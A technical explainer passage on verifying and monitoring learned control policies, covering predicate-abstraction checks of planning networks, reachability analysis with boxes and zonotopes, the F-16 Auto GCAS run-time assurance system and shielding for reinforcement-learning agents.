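When the disagreement comes later in the run, the algorithm also adds each predicate as it would read before the earlier actions. For example, "load at most 6" after unloading one package means "load at most 7" before it. With both predicates, the model can track the fact along the path.

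### A guarantee that can take too long

Because the algorithm replays only one run, it can misjudge a path. The network may not select the actions in the run Z3 returned, but may select them in another run that has the same actions and a different start. A complete test would again need a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues prove that they can do without it, because every round separates at least two states that shared a group. The variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, so there are finitely many states and the loop must end.

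This guarantee doesn't mean the loop will end in a reasonable time. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) puts a four-block task at 10⁸ states or more and a six-block task at 10¹⁰ or more. On one eight-block network, the 2023 loop completed four rounds in 12 hours.

### What the loop settled in 2023

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on 27 networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. In the block-stacking tasks, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In the sliding-tile puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe, and in the transport task, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. Moving a block or tile can fail, which raises the recorded cost of moving it. Some networks take these costs into account and others ignore them.

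The table gives the results with witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours.

| Task | 16 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 4 blocks, using costs | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
| 6 blocks, using costs | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | unresolved |
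| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | safe, 8.1 h | unresolved | unresolved |
| 8 blocks, using costs | unsafe, 3 min | unresolved | unresolved |
| Sliding tiles, ignoring costs | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| Sliding tiles, using costs | unsafe, 2.2 h | unresolved | unresolved |
| Transport | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

In total, the loop proved 14 networks safe, showed 6 to be unsafe and left 7 unresolved. It settled all nine of the smallest networks but only five of the nine largest. The largest have only 128 hidden neurons, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network. Adding blocks increased the running time at least as much as adding neurons. For the smallest networks that ignore costs, the time rose from 9 seconds with four blocks to 8 hours with eight.

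The proofs needed between 19 and 128 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues see a practical limit at around 80, though the two sliding-tile proofs needed well over that. The network's own decisions caused 81 of the 329 rounds in the 14 proofs, and 66 of the 98 rounds in the six runs that found a violation. On the transport task, the researchers suspect that the loop kept testing start states until it found one from which the network actually goes wrong.

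Witness splitting settled three more networks than exclusion, though exclusion was often faster on the easy ones. Search order mattered more. The tool first explores the groups that agree with the unsafe states on the most predicates, so it finds the next false path sooner. Without this rule, it settled seven fewer networks.

For comparison, the researchers translated the networks into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and tried six of its methods. None proved any network safe, though five can in principle prove safety. Two found all six violations, in some cases much faster than the new tool. All six violations occur within four steps of the start, so a checker can find them without reasoning about long runs.

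### Networks that were safe because they got stuck

The networks in the 2023 test could choose impossible actions, such as sliding a tile off the board, which ended the run before it could reach an unsafe state. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, prevented this with a filter that makes the network choose its highest-rated action among the possible ones. With the filter, the 32-unit and 64-unit sliding-tile networks were unsafe, although both had passed without it. The 64-unit network's earlier safety proof had taken nearly 12 hours.

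The two proofs were correct for the rule as written. Replay couldn't have exposed the problem, since it examines only alarms. The filter also makes checking harder, because the network's choice depends on which other actions are possible. Even with several solver improvements, checking one six-block network took over six hours with the filter and under two minutes without it.

The method also needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task, which Mazouni and colleagues list among its main limitations.

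### Looking for the variable that matters

In the truck example, the predicate about the load was unnecessary, because fuel alone determines whether an overloaded truck crosses or waits. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that aims to find the variables that matter before adding predicates. The method starts from the witness, moves some of its variables towards their values in the reached state, and uses Marabou to check whether this can change the network's choice. With a witness of 8 packages and no fuel, lowering the load to 7 doesn't change the choice, so the method can ignore the load. Raising the fuel to 6 does change it, so the method adds a predicate about fuel.

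They also varied where the predicate splits the values. Cutting right at the witness gives "fuel above 0", which is too low. Cutting halfway between the witness and the reached state gives "fuel above 3", which would complete the truck proof in one round.

On real networks, neither idea helped reliably. The researchers compared seven ways of choosing predicates on 18 networks, with ten random seeds each. Methods based on the new test were fastest on seven networks, and methods that used every variable were fastest on five. Choosing variables and cuts at random was fastest on one, and on half of the networks it took at most about ten times as long as the best method. Cutting at the witness generally worked better than cutting halfway.

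The new test reduced the number of predicates added because of the network's decisions. But the loop then needed more rounds and added more predicates for ordinary reasons, so the total hardly changed. The results depended heavily on the seeds, as the truck example would suggest. An eight-block network that the 2023 test had left unresolved passed in at least one of the ten runs, so an "unresolved" result can partly reflect which witnesses the solver happened to return.

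### When the rule limits a probability

The 2023 check counts any possible path to an unsafe state as a violation, however unlikely. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit. It assumes the worst start state and, where the task gives no probabilities, the worst outcome.

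A counterexample is now a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Any of these paths can be false for the same two reasons as before: the task doesn't allow it, or the network wouldn't choose it. The set can also be false even if every path in it is real. Suppose the limit is 25% and the model has two paths to a violation from the same group of start states, each with a probability of 20%. If one is possible only with a starting load of 7 and the other only with a load of 8, no truck faces the combined risk of 40%. Either the task or the network's decisions can make the paths require different start states, so there are four sources of false alarms in all.

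To repair a false set, the algorithm picks a real start state for each path and adds predicates that separate these states, here "load at most 7". On 8 of the 32 test cases, the tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths in a set before their total probability exceeded the limit.

The tool can also work without a fixed limit, tightening the upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure until they are at most five percentage points apart. It did this within 12 hours in 16 of the 32 cases. The best result was for a four-block network, whose probability of failure lies between 17% and 19%. In ten of the 16 cases, the network fails at least 95% of the time. These high failure rates are less alarming because the researchers had changed the tasks so that random mishaps, such as a block dropping onto the table, could cause a violation.

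Those ten cases are also weaker evidence for the abstraction. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the tool only had to find enough real violations to raise the lower bound to 95%. To prove that a risk is low, it has to bring the upper bound down, which it did in only nine of the 32 cases, eight of them with four blocks. In ten others, it showed only that the risk is between 10% and 100%. Of the five general probabilistic model checkers tested, only one solved anything, a single six-block case.

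### Unresolved networks that were mostly unsafe

Putrich and colleagues ran the yes-or-no version of the loop on 26 networks, with a limit of 24 hours. It proved four safe and one unsafe, and left 21 unresolved. Ordinary test runs then found real violations in 18 of the 21. Counting unresolved results as false alarms, as the SLAM team did, would therefore be wrong for at least 18 of these networks. It makes sense to run such tests first and use the slower check only on networks that pass them.

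Changing the kind of policy can make the check easier. Putrich and colleagues trained "formula networks", whose hidden neurons combine yes-or-no facts such as "x equals 3" with "and" or "or", to imitate the original networks. The easiest version to verify left only 10 of the 26 cases unresolved, and one check that had taken over six hours finished in 43 seconds. But 12 of the 16 resolved cases were "unsafe", and these policies reached the goal in 57% of test runs on average, compared with 83% for the original networks.

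In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) trained sets of decision trees to imitate neural networks and checked them with a solver built for trees. A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a number, as most of the loop's predicates do. The tree policies performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

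## Learned controllers: retraining the policy when the check fails

Unlike the planning policies of the last section, which move between a finite number of states, a controller that balances a pole or drives a car deals with angles, positions and speeds that can take any value in a range. Tools usually check such a controller by reachability analysis, which starts with a shape that contains every possible starting state and moves it forward one step at a time. False alarms arise because the shape grows faster than the set of states the controller can reach.

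An engineer who gets a false alarm can refine the check, as in CEGAR. If the policy is learned, the engineer can also retrain it until it passes the check.

### How a box outgrows the states inside it

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable a lowest and a highest value. At each step, the tool works out which actions the policy can choose from states inside the box, applies the equations of motion and draws a new box around the result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that computing the exact set of next states is generally intractable for neural-network controllers. If no box contains an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, the controller is safe for that long.

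Take a car rocking back and forth at the bottom of a valley. On a graph of position against speed, in suitable units, its state moves around in a circle. Suppose the state turns by 45 degrees at each step. With x for position and v for speed, the equations are:

new x = 0.71 (x + v)

new v = 0.71 (v − x)

(0.71 is short for 1/√2.) The car starts with x and v both between −1 and 1, and a position above 1.8 is unsafe.

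After one step, x can be as large as 0.71 × (1 + 1), or 1.41, and so can v. The new box runs from −1.41 to 1.41 in both x and v. The states the car can actually reach form the starting square rotated 45 degrees, which fills only half of this box. For example, the box includes a car with x and v both at 1.41, but a real car reaches x = 1.41 only from x = v = 1, and its speed after the step is 0.

The second step starts from the whole box, including its impossible corners. The computed x can now reach 0.71 × (1.41 + 1.41), or 2, so the check raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because after two steps the real states have made a quarter turn and fill the original square again, and no real car ever gets beyond 1.41. Each further step makes the box another 41% wider, so after ten steps it runs from −32 to 32. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls such growth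 "excess conservatism".

### Shapes that fit better

The error arises because the boxes don't record how x and v depend on each other. A tool can avoid it by keeping the formulas as well as the boxes. Two steps together replace x with v and v with −x, so calculating directly from the starting values shows that both stay within ±1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses step-by-step boxes by default and adds these multi-step formulas where tighter bounds are needed.

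Another option is a zonotope, a shape described by a centre and a list of arrows. Each point in it is the centre plus the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The starting square has one arrow along each axis. A turn rotates the arrows, so the zonotope fits the real states exactly, however many steps the car takes.

Zonotopes lose precision at the policy's decisions instead. Suppose the policy pushes left when x is below 0.5 and right otherwise. The tool then has to cut the shape at 0.5 and move the two parts separately. Cutting a box gives two boxes, but cutting a rotated square can give a triangle. A triangle is not a zonotope, so the tool has to draw a larger zonotope around it.

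Octagons, which Astrée uses for variables in a program, lie between the two. Their sides can run diagonally, so an octagon would fit the square exactly after a 45-degree turn, but not after a 30-degree turn. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the shape matters for policies that choose partly at random. Their tool computes an upper bound on the probability of failure. In one task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The bound was 63% with rectangles and 0 with octagons, in about the same computing time. The policy was safe, so the 63% came entirely from the rectangles and from a shortcut that merges a new group of states into an older one that contains it. Without the shortcut, rectangles gave a bound of 0.6%, but the run took 91 minutes instead of 30.

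More elaborate shapes can give worse bounds. On a cruise-control task, Bacci and Parker tried shapes whose sides followed the policy's own decision boundaries, and the bound rose to 47%, from 8% with octagons. Within a three-hour limit, they could check only seven steps of cruise control and six of a balancing pendulum.

### Cutting up the start region

A tool can also keep using boxes but start with smaller ones. If it cuts the car's starting square into four, each piece still grows by 41% per step but starts at half the width. After two steps no box goes beyond 1.5, and the alarm disappears. It returns at the third step, when one of the boxes reaches 2.12. Avoiding the alarm for ten steps takes 55 pieces along each side, or 3,025 in all. A cart with a pole has four variables instead of two, and cutting each variable's range into 55 would give more than nine million pieces.

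The policy also increases the number of boxes, because the tool has to follow both parts of any box that lies across a threshold where the policy switches from one action to another. If this happened to every box at every step, one box would become more than a million after 20 steps. Tools can drop a box that lies inside another with the same action, but they may still run out of memory.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 control problems. In one, a network must bring a small four-rotor aircraft to a set height and hold it there. CROWN-Reach, which is related to α,β-CROWN, split the start region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove that the network meets this requirement. CORA, which uses a more flexible kind of zonotope, took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for a start region one hundredth as wide in each direction.

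Only CORA proved anything about balancing a pole, and only after the start region was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of the four directions, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the error builds up because the controller makes a new decision every 0.02 seconds. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem, where simulated runs looked stable but CORA's computed set "explodes over time".

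Of 23 cases, CORA proved 14, counting the reduced pole problem, found real violations in 7 and left 2 unresolved. It simulates random runs before attempting a proof and reports a violation only if a run breaks the rule, so an oversized set leads to an unresolved result rather than a false alarm.

All of these controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the list of cases the tools could settle has hardly changed since 2025. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also consider scale the main obstacle to checking policies over many steps. They add that transformers, the networks behind language models, are especially hard to check because they base each decision on a history of varying length and use operations that existing abstractions handle poorly.

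### Training on groups of states

One problem in the competition shows how much verification depends on the policy. Two networks of the same size steer a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states, to make it less sensitive to small differences. CORA verified the ordinary network in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one.

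*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) builds the check into the training. It divides the states into boxes and trains a network that receives only the limits of the agent's current box, so the network chooses the same action everywhere in that box. This prevents the kind of false alarm described in the last section, which the policy's own decisions caused. It also makes the check faster, because the tool runs the network once per box without analysing its neurons. For the mountain car, with a network of two 200-neuron layers, the check took 29 seconds, while the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 needed just over an hour for a conventional network of the same size.

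The equations of motion can still cause false alarms in Trainify, because it draws boxes around the next states, as Peper and colleagues do. When the check fails, Trainify splits the boxes where the rule fails and retrains the network. For example, if the car might not reach the hilltop from positions between 0 and 0.2, Trainify cuts that box at 0.1. The split makes the check more precise and lets the retrained network choose a different action in each half.

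Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the counterexamples may be false, but Trainify doesn't check for this before splitting the boxes. Replaying a counterexample would require knowing which starting state leads to the bad box, and the grouping hides this. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training and checking because finer boxes also lead to better policies. That trade is hard to judge because they report the average training time per round (between 6 seconds and 13 minutes) but not the number of rounds.

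Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on 16 combinations of network and rule across six small control tasks. It ended with a proof for all 16, and its policies scored about as well as conventional ones. Verisig proved 8 of the 16 for the conventional policies, but six of the other cases involved rules it does not support, so the difference in totals exaggerates Trainify's advantage. Verisig returned "unknown" for the remaining two, and simulated runs then broke the rule in both.

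### VESPA: practising where the check failed

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished policy and retrains it on the regions the check reports. Its policies are decision trees, whose thresholds cut a box exactly into smaller boxes, each with a single action.

König and colleagues test the method on two standard tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the run fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. MountainCarContinuous is the mountain car task with pushes of varying strength, and the car must reach the top within 200 steps. They use boxes for CartPole, where the policy switches often between actions, and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where the car's position and speed are closely linked.

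If part of a box leaves the safe region, VESPA traces that part back to where it was ten steps earlier, because at the moment of the violation it would be too late for the policy to learn anything useful. For the car, VESPA traces back to the start, because a car that misses the deadline may have gone wrong at any point. Half of the new practice runs begin in these earlier regions and half begin as usual. VESPA checks the retrained policy, discards it if it does worse, and repeats the process up to 11 times for CartPole and 5 times for the car.

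For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only the usual starting states. The CartPole score is the number of steps the pole stays up, with a maximum of 500.

| | Before | VESPA | Usual starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average verified steps, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: checks that ended the run by running out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
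| CartPole: average score | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs ending in a safe policy | – | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, VESPA reached as many verified steps after two rounds as ordinary retraining did after ten. The final figures are lower limits because most runs stopped when the check ran out of memory. No policy passed the check for all 200 steps. On the mountain car, policies retrained with VESPA were usually safe from every starting position, though ordinary retraining did nearly as well. The 60 runs started from only six different policies, each in two versions that behave identically.

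A high score before retraining is weak evidence of safety. One decision tree for CartPole with a nearly perfect score failed within 200 steps from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

### How many of the alarms were false

In an appendix, König and colleagues measured how much larger their boxes were than necessary. They moved 18,581 boxes from the CartPole checks forward by one step and compared each result with the smallest possible box. The median excess was at most 0.02% of the width.

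A box that is even slightly too wide can cross one of the tree's thresholds. The tool then splits off a sliver that contains no real state and moves it forward under the other action. The sliver's path may then lead far away from anything the cart really does.

To find out how much this mattered, König and colleagues went back to the part of the start region that led to the first violation, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and checked each one again. In 16 of 21 cases (76%), all the smaller boxes got past the step at which the check had originally failed. Together the boxes cover the same starting states, so the original violation was false in those cases. The 63.8 steps verified at the outset therefore understate how long the policies stayed safe, though each policy may still fail at a later step.

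The results for the mountain car were very different. For each of six policies, the researchers divided the start region into 1,024 pieces and simulated 1,024 runs from every piece. The check had failed to prove 2,737 pieces safe, and 2,698 of these contained a run that missed the deadline, so at most 39 alarms (1.4%) were false. Better-fitting shapes and a finely divided start region probably explain much of the difference, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

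In the main text, König and colleagues argue that because training on the counterexamples clearly helps, false ones either do not occur or are too rare to harm the training. The appendix shows that they do occur in CartPole. It is plausible that they are too rare to do harm, since after three rounds VESPA was ahead of ordinary retraining in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in 5.

### What it costs to retrain on a false alarm

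Training on a violation that could never happen may help because the reported region is often close to states that are actually dangerous. A policy that learns to recover from that region keeps a wider safety margin, which also makes the proof easier. This makes the CartPole result harder to interpret, because a policy can gain verified steps by becoming safer or just by becoming easier to check, and the number of verified steps does not show which happened.

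Nobody has to read these alarms, so a 76% false alarm share is far less of a burden than it would be for Google's programmers. The direct effect is more computing time, since each round of VESPA takes 100,000 training steps and a new check. The check took a median of three minutes for CartPole and 23 seconds for the car.

The policy may also get worse at its task. After retraining with VESPA, the average CartPole policy kept the pole up for 423 steps instead of 496. The median was still 492, so a minority of policies must have lost many steps. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because practice runs stopped at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps. But the comparison group's practice runs also stopped at step 200, and its policies lost only 19 steps on average. Starting half of the runs in the reported regions therefore probably caused some of the loss. The data do not show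 whether false alarms were responsible, because real alarms would also have drawn practice away from ordinary situations.

Training only on confirmed violations would address this, but neither König and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tried it. It would change little for the mountain car, where simulated runs confirmed nearly every alarm, but it could discard the most valuable alarms for CartPole. Simulation would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs from 12 starting states in 100 million, so the alarm would be rejected as false.

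## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: checks that take over in flight

A false alarm during training wastes computing time and may make the policy slightly worse, but a check that runs during operation has to act on each alarm at once. In this arrangement, called run-time assurance, a monitor tracks the system's state and the commands it receives, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor predicts a safety violation.

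The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in flight to keep F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it for pilots who have passed out, become disoriented or stopped watching their altitude. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

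The monitor needs no knowledge of how the pilot makes decisions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the same arrangement can therefore supervise a neural network, and that the check gets no harder as the network grows. Proving a network safe before deployment does get harder with its size.

### Predicting the escape

Auto GCAS predicts whether an escape maneuver started now would still clear the ground. The aircraft always escapes the same way, by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by the NASA project manager, Skoog, divides the prediction into the delay before the aircraft responds, the roll and pull-up, and the climb that follows.

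The computer compares this path with a digital map. It collects the terrain heights in an area around the expected path and keeps only the highest point in each band of distance from the aircraft. This is an abstraction much like those in the first section. A peak off to the left counts as if it were straight ahead, so the system may predict a collision with a hill that the aircraft would miss.

According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot starts the escape maneuver as soon as the predicted escape path touches this outline. It hands control back once the aircraft is clear, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time.

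### Margins in metres and in seconds

The map, the navigation system and the model of the aircraft all contain errors, so the system needs safety margins. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees with its wings level, at 200 metres per second, loses 100 metres of height every second and needs about 135 metres to pull up at 5 g. The ground may be 30 metres higher than the map shows, and the aircraft may be 20 metres lower than its instruments show. The autopilot may also respond 0.3 seconds later than the model predicts, during which the aircraft drops another 30 metres. To allow for all three errors at once, the system has to start the pull-up 80 metres higher, which is 0.8 seconds before the last possible moment.

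In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the aircraft loses only about 35 metres of altitude per second. The same three errors now add up to 60 metres, but the aircraft takes 1.7 seconds to descend that far. A margin that a pilot would hardly notice in a steep dive can therefore cause an irritating interruption in low, shallow flight. These numbers are invented, but Skoog's team also measured margins in time instead of distance, because time accounts for dive angle and speed. One aim of their flight tests was to find out how much error the navigation, the map and the autopilot actually introduced.

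CEGAR would replay a doubtful alarm and add detail to the model, but in the steep dive, one second of extra analysis would use up more than the whole margin. The system can only intervene or not intervene, so it has to choose one even when the result is unresolved.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS must not start an escape during landing or aerial refuelling, when a subsystem it depends on has failed, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. Its conservative margins don't protect the aircraft in these conditions, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe.

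### Why preventing collisions comes third

The design requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. According to Shapiro's Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, the first means that the system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. The second means that it must let pilots fly low, use weapons against ground targets and fly in close formation. A sudden 5 g pull-up could be dangerous in some of these situations.

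Earlier collision-avoidance systems had shown the need for this order. They only warned the pilot, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) report that so many warnings were unnecessary that pilots quickly learned to tune them out or switch the systems off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up (an automatic climb with no collision imminent) would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Preventing unwanted fly-ups therefore also protects lives, because a system that is switched off can't prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where missing a person in the way is much worse than reopening the doors unnecessarily.

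Real emergencies are also rare. Suppose 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, and the system saves two of them annually. One unwanted fly-up per 1,000 flight hours would mean 120 a year, or 60 for every save. To meet Coverity's limit of one false alarm in every five alarms, the whole fleet could have only one unwanted fly-up every two years.

### Measuring a nuisance against the pilot's own judgement

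It's hard to establish afterwards whether a fly-up was necessary, because it changes the aircraft's path, and an alert pilot might have pulled up half a second later anyway. The developers therefore defined an unwanted activation, or nuisance, by its timing. A fly-up is not a nuisance if it happens after a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

To find that point, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the recovery was. The developers used these results to set the limit at 1.5 seconds of "time available", where zero means the aircraft would just scrape the ground. A fly-up that starts with less than 1.5 seconds left doesn't count as a nuisance.

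In the earlier example, the steep dive meets this limit and the shallow one doesn't. For such cases, Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the margins for low flying but gives less protection.

The 1.5-second limit depends on how people react to the system, as Google's "effective false positives" do, and does not measure false alarms in the sense used for software. A pilot who knowingly dives lower than most pilots would dare might get a fly-up with one second left, and the definition would not count it as a nuisance even though no crash was coming. But a fly-up that saves an unconscious pilot with two seconds to spare would break the limit.

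### Test flights and saves

An experimental F-16 had flown earlier versions of the system for 22 years. According to Skoog's slides, the aircraft made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots, and in 1995 the system prevented the loss of the aircraft.

For the final tests, the team simulated every collision run first. Over smooth terrain, it planned to begin with at least 4 seconds to spare and reduce this in steps to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. On other flights, the team looked specifically for nuisances. Shapiro reports that by the autumn of 2010 the programme had recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent and representative, this would put the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The result is weak evidence of how often the system would interrupt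 a pilot who didn't need help, because the crews provoked many of these fly-ups on purpose.

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS in late 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. While the instructor was still shouting over the radio, the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

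The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Either pilot count exceeds the 10 lives the Air Force had expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the company's totals, as minimums, in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. These totals are strong evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it. Calculating the share of its activations that are false would also require the number of unwanted fly-ups in service.

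### A gentler takeover

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the autopilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter that takes over gradually. It also predicts an escape, in this case a level turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

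Here h is the margin and β is a number the designers choose. If β is 1, the escape has 5% of the control when the margin is 3, 37% when it is 1, and 100% when it reaches 0.

The researchers tried this in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test flight-control software. A human pilot deliberately pushed against limits on height, position and g-force. The filter completed all 14 test points, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft's response is more complicated than the model's.

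Near the minimum height, the filter intervened earlier than necessary. When the pilot kept pushing against the limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bobbing by giving the escape maneuver a larger share of control near the limit, but the pilot would have less control there. Blending makes each unwanted intervention milder, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

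### Shields for learned agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding for such agents in 2018. Their shield uses a simplified model of the environment to identify actions that could lead to a safety violation. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

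The line of ten cells from the first section shows how this can reduce reward. Suppose the agent can stay put or move one or two cells to the right, cell 9 is unsafe, and the agent earns a reward for each step it spends on cell 8. A shield that assumes a dry floor blocks the two-cell move from cell 7 and any move from cell 8. If the shield allows for a slippery floor, where a one-cell move may slide to two, it also blocks the one-cell move from cell 7. When the floor is dry, that extra block is a false alarm, and it keeps an agent on cell 7 from ever earning the reward.

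Krasowski and colleagues compared several kinds of override in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, projection changes the agent's action to the closest safe one, and replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as a fail-safe manoeuvre. Replacement worked best on simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks, even though it is comparatively simple.

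Shielding can also slow down training. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), where the shield has to be built without a ready-made model of the environment, shielded agents usually took much longer to reach similar performance. Most of the extra time went into constructing the shield.

In a more recent experiment, an override improved performance. The policies in *Learning When to Act* (2026) choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits are better because they save communication. The table shows what happened without the override and the penalty for triggering it.

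| Simulated task | Average wait with override | Average wait without |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| CartPole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Control also got worse on two of the tasks. A measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled for CartPole and tripled for the quadrotor. Since the experiment removed the override and the penalty together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

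### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the programme included 21 test flights, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks.

The agents flew under several layers of checks. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that this core system dates from the late 1990s and did not change when the Air Force added machine learning. A safety pilot on board could take over. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, says the tests also had "knock-it-off" criteria for breaking off an engagement, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

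An earlier safety analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), describes how such layers work together in a test of a neural network flying in formation. A run-time monitor prevents collisions, the safety trips act as a second switch, and extra space between the aircraft gives the safety pilots time to recover. Each layer adds a margin, so the outermost one may interrupt the agent long before any danger.

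In 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A used data from an onboard sensor to intercept a live target 27 times over eight flights (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). Safe flights alone cannot show how good the policy is, because a poor policy with good safety trips could also fly safely.

### How a shield changes what the agent learns

An agent that trains under a shield may come to rely on it. Suppose the agent on the line stands on cell 8 and tries to move right. The shield makes it stay, and the agent collects the reward. If the training software records that moving right earned the reward, the agent learns to keep trying to move right, and without the shield it would move to cell 9.

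Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark includes several ways to account for the shield's interventions during training. The software can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the shield intervenes, record the safe action in place of the one the agent chose, or do both. In their experiments, the penalty improved training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that agents will be "overly reliant" on a shield if it is switched off suddenly. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. If the shield were active nine times out of ten, the agent on cell 8 would reach cell 9 on one attempt in ten and learn from the penalty. This is fine in a simulation, or where a violation does little harm, but it would be too dangerous for training an aircraft in flight.

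In one variant of the *Learning When to Act* experiment, which used a fixed waiting time, the override fired on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps. As a result, the system behaved like a conventional controller, and most of its performance did not come from the learned policy.

A shield also changes which states the agent visits. With the slippery-floor shield, an agent that reaches cell 7 gets stuck, so it learns to jump from 6 to 8. Once it has learned this, it never visits cell 7, so the shield no longer blocks the move from there. The number of interventions falls, but the shield is as overcautious as before. *Learning When to Act* likewise attributes part of the override's benefit to its influence on which policies the agent can learn.

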